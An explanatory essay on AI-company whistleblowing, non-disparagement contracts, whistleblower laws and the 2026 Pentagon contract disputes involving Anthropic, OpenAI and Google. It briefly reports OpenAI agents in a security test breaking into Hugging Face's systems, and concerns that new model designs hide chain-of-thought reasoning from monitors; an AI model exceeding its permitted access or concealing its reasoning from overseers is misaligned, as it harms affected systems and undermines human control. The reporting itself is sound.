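Pressure from more than 700 OpenAI employees brought Sam Altman back in November 2023. Six months later the company abandoned the contracts it had been asking departing staff to sign, after one former employee refused to sign and a reporter obtained the documents. Neither of them could withhold work from OpenAI, but the company gave way because outsiders had learned something it wanted to keep private.

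Refusal depends on how many people refuse and how hard they are to replace, whereas disclosure works through whoever receives the information. A reporter can publish it, a regulator can investigate, and a customer can cancel an order. Disclosure takes only one person, and an easily replaced junior engineer may know something as damaging as anything the company's chief scientist knows. At Google in 2018, a few posts and leaks came before thousands of signatures. But disclosure achieves nothing unless someone outside the company has the power and the will to act, and the person who speaks out cannot control what happens next.

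Suppose 100 people know about a danger their company is hiding, and each has a 2 per cent chance of making it public. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent. A contract that cuts each person's chance to 0.5 per cent lowers this to 39 per cent. If the company instead tells only ten people and uses no contract, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The figures are invented, but they suggest why employers restrict access to files as well as demanding silence.

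### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

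Companies often pay departing staff to keep quiet, usually with something extra, such as severance. OpenAI instead threatened to take away compensation its staff had already earned, so it paid nothing extra for their silence. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had signed an agreement to keep quiet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more capable. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which put his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values that equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

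The day after the Vox report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause, so Kokotajlo kept his.

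OpenAI had little reason to defend the clause once the public knew of it. The clause was meant to prevent bad publicity but was now causing it, and the few hundred researchers OpenAI competes to hire could read the coverage. Dropping the clause also cost OpenAI no revenue, whereas dropping the contracts that Google's staff opposed would have cost Google revenue.

### Who signed the letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox report, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have important information about the risks of their systems, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

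Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee who had signed the 2023 pause letter while there, and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name.

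Anonymous signatures would weaken a threat to resign, because managers could not tell whom they might lose. Anonymity matters less in a letter asking for the freedom to speak. Four current employees signed this one without giving their names, which was some evidence that staff feared reprisals. However, readers had to trust the organisers that these people existed.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. The three lent their standing to the letter, as academics had lent theirs to Google's staff in 2018.

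The signatories did not mention Maven, Google's 2018 protest or military work. They acknowledged that they were "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues" but named no predecessors. Journalists made the connection later. Clubic's 2026 French report *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* mentions Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon contract in its account of a dispute over DeepMind's non-disparagement clause.

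### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements forbidding criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. This would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreement as it applied to warnings about AI. A company could still forbid former staff from complaining about pay or the chief executive's character. The signatories did not define "risk-related", and an employee who objected to a military contract might have had to argue that the objection qualified.

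Under the letter's second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Reports to a typical internal hotline go to the company's own lawyers or managers, who may be responsible for the problem. The proposed process would also let people outside the company receive those reports.

The third asked companies to support open criticism and let current and former staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, provided they protected trade secrets. By contrast, most confidentiality agreements bar employees from saying anything about their work without permission.

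The letter's fourth principle was the most contentious. It asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing more than necessary, and should use a company's anonymous reporting process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go public directly.

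### How the companies responded

OpenAI said it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and was proud of its safety record, while Google declined to comment to the New York Times. The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. The hotline met part of the letter's second principle, which also called for a channel to regulators and an independent body.

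In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and told the people who had signed them that it would not enforce the clauses. No company is known to have adopted all four of the letter's principles.

A serious objection to the principle on confidential information was that disclosures could reveal model designs, since a document that proves a model is dangerous may also explain how to build it. AI companies spend billions of dollars on designs that a competitor could copy from a short description, and foreign governments want them too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the 2026 arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings.

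Having many people who can disclose makes disclosure powerful but also risky, because staff may be wrong about the danger. If 100 people can each decide to publish, the most easily alarmed of them effectively decides for all, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. In the example above, if each person had a 2 per cent chance of making a mistaken disclosure, the chance of at least one would be 87 per cent.

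The signatories' proposal was a partial answer, because companies could protect their secrets by building a channel that staff trusted, which would give people less reason to talk to reporters. But the signatories did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company would tend to say that its process had worked, and a worried employee would tend to disagree.

### From the letter to the statute book

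In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI responded that its policies protected staff who made lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC investigates in private, and the complaint has no known outcome.

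That September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The signatories used their standing as insiders to support a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, but they revealed no particular danger. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

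Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at developers of the most powerful models. The developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting certain dangers to managers with authority to act, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the response, which comes close to part of the letter's second principle.

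A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They may report to the company or the authorities, and may go public if nobody acts on a report or the danger is imminent.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill on 15 May 2025, and U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists both Democratic and Republican sponsors. A press release from his office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, justified the bill by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. The bill would protect people who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to LegisLetter's public summary, *S.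 1792*. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so Grassley will lose his chairmanship of the Judiciary Committee.

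| Law | What staff may report | To whom | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of the act | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | The company, authorities and, under conditions, the public | In force for the AI Act since August |
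| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and substantial and specific dangers | Managers, the Justice Department, Congress | Not passed |

Congress could also undo California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft package from two House members that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The draft has its own whistleblower provisions, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

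### What the laws leave unprotected

The right-to-warn signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks they feared were legal. SB 53 only partly closes this gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths would not qualify for protection unless the company had also broken a law. The law also protects only safety staff, which excludes a software engineer who happens to find evidence of the same danger.

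Grassley's bill would set a lower bar, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. They illustrate the gap in current law with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

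Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects someone who goes straight to a reporter or shows a document to an outside researcher. The EU directive does so only in limited circumstances, and many of the leading companies' researchers work in California or London, where it does not apply. Neither American measure would have protected the Google employees who told Gizmodo about Maven in 2018, because the contract was lawful and they were talking to journalists.

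Even a protected employee has to prove that the company punished her for speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues think this uncertainty is enough to discourage others from speaking up.

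### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind kept a non-disparagement clause in its British contracts for more than two years after OpenAI dropped its own. On 21 October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, who had left over Google's military work, posted the wording of a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, the year of the right-to-warn letter. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

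Sofia Liguori, who had just resigned, told the BBC about the same restriction that day. Current staff then checked their own contracts, and dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. Four days later a spokesperson said the company had removed the clause's post-employment part from new hires' contracts.

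Existing contracts stayed the same, and staff wanted Google to change those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. A promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than removing it, because managers can withdraw the promise later. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, based on conversations with Liguori and current employees, that by 1 December the company was considering amending the old contracts.

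British law already limited the clause. The Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and tend to show something such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A former researcher who revealed a dangerous flaw might have had a defence, but the act does not obviously protect one who said that Google should not sell AI to armies, because that is an opinion about lawful business.

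Few employees will take Google to court over such a question. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one told the Washington Post. The clause probably had most of its effect on people who never spoke to a lawyer, and nobody can count the criticisms they kept to themselves. Google, like OpenAI, backed down within days once the text was public, though it had not acted when Kirsch raised the matter privately.

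### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on ways to keep AI systems under human control. Korbak and Balesni were particularly concerned with monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, which researchers can read for signs that the model is misbehaving. They feared that companies would adopt new designs that hid more of this reasoning.

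*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to send it to Greenblatt and that it contained none of the company's secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt was also helping METR with that investigation.

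On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that a new technique in OpenAI's latest model, Astra, made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, Balesni said, named Greenblatt as the suspected source. The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

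OpenAI gave brief reasons for the firings. Korbak wrote on X that he was told verbally that he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, and that "nothing was put in writing", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said the company told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruitment work, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so the case against Wang remains unclear.

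A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to The Information and argue that they had no motive to, because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was writing its policies while the work was under way. Korbak believes the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

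OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The full note, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify the further breach or accuse any of the three of being The Information's source.

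The widely read blog Astral Codex Ten says the leak accusations "now seem to be false" and that OpenAI dismissed people close to the problem to make a point. The post offers no evidence for this and urges AI staff to organise, so it adds little to the researchers' own denials. The researchers' account is more detailed than OpenAI's, but a company that cites secret information cannot easily publish its proof. Any employer trying to trace a leak would worry about staff using disappearing messages for work with an outside researcher, even if, as Korbak says, this is ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley.

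The 2026 case had a precedent in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both years the staff in question were talking to outside specialists, whom the right-to-warn letter named as proper recipients of concerns as long as trade secrets were protected. The main question in the 2026 case was who decides whether trade secrets were protected, and OpenAI made that decision after the conversations had taken place.

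California's new law would only partly help the three. It probably covers them as safety staff, and it covers any warnings they gave senior colleagues about a catastrophic risk. It does not cover messages to Greenblatt. If they sued and showed that their internal warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

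Their open letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and to set clear rules for contact with them. It makes no legal claim. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. OpenAI has since announced that it ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic gave METR's staff similar access that autumn and told its own employees they could share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures.

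## When the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use

Early in 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept terms that let it use their systems for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government banned its products from military work. OpenAI and Google signed, although hundreds of their employees had asked them to refuse. Google's employees had used the same method successfully against Maven, also a Pentagon project, but this time it failed.

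### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company was the first of the leading AI developers on those networks. Its model, Claude, was helping with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

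On 9 January 2026 a Pentagon memo gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept terms permitting any lawful use. In late February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set Anthropic a much earlier deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th. He threatened to remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems and label the company a supply-chain risk if it kept its limits on military use. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards.

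The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons. He announced this in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense). He called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and another treated Claude as essential to it.

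The two limits were much narrower than what Google's staff had demanded in 2018. Amodei supported foreign intelligence work and the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical, but objected that current models are not reliable enough to run them. Both limits would have allowed Maven's drone-video software, since it analyzed footage of foreign territory and analysts reviewed what it flagged.

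Amodei's objection to surveillance explains why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record shows little, but AI can assemble millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. If so, Anthropic was not asking it to give up anything it wanted, and the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI. Amodei conceded that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it could choose another supplier.

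Accounts differ on who was trying to change the contract. Amodei wrote that the two uses had never been part of Anthropic's agreements, while the Washington Post reported that the company had sought to add a clause excluding them. Both accounts could be right if the earlier contract relied on Anthropic's general usage rules and the company wanted those rules written into the contract.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

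About an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. He first told military contractors to stop using Claude even for their civilian business, then later narrowed the ban to their Pentagon work. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

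On 3 March Hegseth made the designation under two laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic was not an adversary, found that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly about AI policy, and permanently blocked the designation under that law.

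The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under this act. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

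The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm, though Henderson thought the act required malice. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

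The majority also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. On this reasoning, a supplier that insists on limits to how the military uses its product can lose its military business and its place in other contractors' military work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the act in the same way against other American suppliers. The employees who organised against Maven did not have to consider this risk, because the Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving.

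Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the ban under the second law remained in force.

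### OpenAI's contract and the joint letter

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. It also claimed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ever had. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

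OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen this limit by changing the policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. But the clauses it published give a date only for the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous systems, and none of those clauses states that later changes have no effect.

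The company relied more on its technical controls. It keeps the model on cloud servers, runs its own filters, and assigns staff with security clearances to work alongside the military. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself. That seems right for a drone that has lost its data link, but software on a distant server could choose the target for a drone with a working link.

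On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced additions to the contract. Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance using purchased personal data, the example Amodei had given. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" means the ban does not rule out unintentional surveillance, but the change was substantial and was the clearest concession by any company in the dispute. OpenAI's researchers had joined the backlash and can claim some of the credit. Altman later apologised for actions he called "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

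Employees of Google and OpenAI had meanwhile begun signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which called on the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands over domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Early on, The Decoder counted 175 signatories at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

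The letter's signatories thought the Pentagon was telling each company that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026). The reasoning is sound if each company would refuse as long as its rivals did, but sign with the Pentagon if it expected them to. In that case, a rumour could be enough to make them all sign. But the letter revealed where employees stood, and the companies needed to know what one another's executives would do. OpenAI's executives signed with the Pentagon the same day the deadline expired.

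### How far the pressure reached inside DeepMind

Most of what outsiders know about the struggle inside Google comes from Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), a much longer account than his article about the contract. In January, after federal officers shot and killed two people, Turner began trying to end Google's sales to immigration authorities. He soon turned his attention to the Pentagon.

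Turner doubted that sit-ins, strikes or even a mass resignation of engineers would move Google. He reasoned that Google could replace a hundred research engineers but that a few people were irreplaceable, so he chose one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis and DeepMind had signed it too.

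On 26 February Turner posted a message on DeepMind's internal discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Because he understood that Google disapproved of organising through large channels, he privately asked them to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 staff signed within a day or two. They asked for no surveillance of American citizens and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner later regretted limiting the first demand to Americans, because it made a concession before any negotiation began.

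On 9 March employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief, organised by the non-profit Protect Democracy, in support of Anthropic's lawsuits. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of them were from DeepMind. Turner had recruited eight of the eighteen and also persuaded Dean to sign. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not, even though Turner had warned its lawyers that the government could use the same threat against Google next.

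The New York Times reported that month that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief had deepened their doubts. A former official told the paper that some in the administration feared Google could "bow out again". The 2018 protest was still hurting Google's standing with some Pentagon officials eight years later.

Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March. He brought a 25-page proposal that he had drafted during his holidays and shown to experts in military and surveillance law. It would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, while permitting uses such as missile defence. Dean would have appointed a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days, but if executives overruled it, all the company's AI staff would learn of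 it in an annual report. Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to resign unless Google adopted something like it, and several senior employees had signalled that they would back him.

By Turner's account, Dean did not take up the offer to head the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to subordinates who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. When he pressed for a faster decision, the policy staff stopped replying. Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that Google would never sign a contract allowing any lawful use.

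The people who could have stopped the contract therefore listened to him, but none of them made a public threat. Turner infers that Dean never made one, since it would probably have produced at least one binding term. That is plausible but unproven, because Dean might have pressed Pichai in private and lost. Turner does not disclose the details of his lunch with Dean, and he advises readers to discount his characterisations because they cannot check them.

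Dean left Google in August with three colleagues to found an AI company, after Pichai had tried in several meetings to keep them. They said they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner credits Dean with keeping his pledge but admits that no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon. Pichai's efforts support Turner's view that Dean had unusual bargaining power, but by the time Dean left, he had lost the chance to use it over the contract.

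Turner also failed to get the kind of outside support that academics gave Google's staff in 2018. He was at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI when he learned of Hegseth's ultimatum. Stuart Russell, who heads the association's steering committee and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, told the audience that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket". The association promised its members a poll on a statement supporting Anthropic but, according to Turner, never held it. He says its interim director gave shifting reasons, including that Anthropic had already stood firm. Turner did not persuade Yoshua Bengio to make a statement either. The organisers of the 2018 letter were criticising a company, whereas a statement in 2026 meant opposing the president, and Turner suspects that fear of the administration partly explains the lack of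 support.

### The letter of 27 April

By mid-April the press was reporting that Google was negotiating its own classified contract. Host (2026) reported in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* that Google had proposed restrictions on domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, while accepting "all lawful uses". On Monday 27 April employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse.

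DeepMind staff coordinated the letter. The Irish Times reported more than 560 signatures, the Washington Post more than 600 and, two days later, Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) more than 700. About two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud unit. More than 18 were principals, directors or vice-presidents. About two-thirds of signatories gave their names. One organiser told the Financial Times that they took "a lot of inspiration" from the Maven protest.

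The signatories asked Google to "reject any classified workloads", meaning any use of its AI on secret government networks. This went well beyond the position of Anthropic, which had sold Claude for classified work and wanted to continue. They argued that otherwise harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". A supplier can enforce a restriction only if it can detect a breach, and on a classified network its staff may not see what the customer is doing, which leaves it relying on the customer's word.

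OpenAI's arrangement is the best reply to this argument, because it puts the company's filters and cleared staff inside the network. The signatories could answer that cleared staff may not tell their managers or the public what they see, and that a filter can detect a forbidden request but not how an officer uses the response to a permitted one. Turner writes that even Amodei does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. So OpenAI's controls make a breach harder, but cannot provide the guarantee the signatories wanted.

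Refusing all classified work would also block military uses that few signatories opposed, such as translation or missile defence. Turner signed the letter but preferred specific bans with audits that respected secrecy. He considered a blanket refusal better than no limit.

### What Google signed

Google signed the contract within hours of receiving the letter. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 that night and says the company never announced it internally. The Information reported the terms the next day, citing one person familiar with them, and Business Standard also published them. The government has not yet released the text.

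The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides accept that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons. The clause ends with a qualification, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

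| | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, as reported in April |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not", if intentional, including through purchased data | "Should not", if mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Will not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not", including target selection, without appropriate oversight |
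| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Means of checking | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | None reported |

Lawyers usually read "shall not" in a contract as a prohibition and "should not" as a recommendation. "Intended" adds little restriction, since a customer can use a product for something its supplier never intended. Turner concludes that the clause is not binding, and he is probably right. It might still help Google in court as evidence of what both sides had agreed, but Google would first have to learn of a breach.

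The phrase about human oversight is also ambiguous, because it can apply to both activities or only to weapons. If it applies to both, the clause does not discourage the Pentagon from conducting mass surveillance of Americans as long as an official supervises it. The contract, as reported, also does not define "appropriate", so an officer who approves each suggested target in a few seconds might count as providing appropriate oversight.

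The only remaining limit is the law, and the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful before anyone outside can object. In early 2026 the administration maintained that it could legally kill people on boats it accused of carrying drugs, but experts in international law disputed this. A supplier that agreed with the experts would have no say under these terms.

Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus that no one should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A spokesperson said the company was providing "API access to our commercial models", which means that customers' software sends requests to the model through a standard interface. Turner guesses that Google cannot monitor these requests when the work is secret, even though the phrase suggests it can, because the servers sit inside an isolated government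 cluster. He doesn't know this, but an army is unlikely to send its mission plans to a company's ordinary data centre.

### The resignations

Fewer people are known to have resigned over the contract than over Maven. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, announced in June that he was leaving and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that he called the decision "unavoidable". Turner left the same month and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. In mid-July, Turner knew of no one besides himself and Mayrhofer who had left over the contract.

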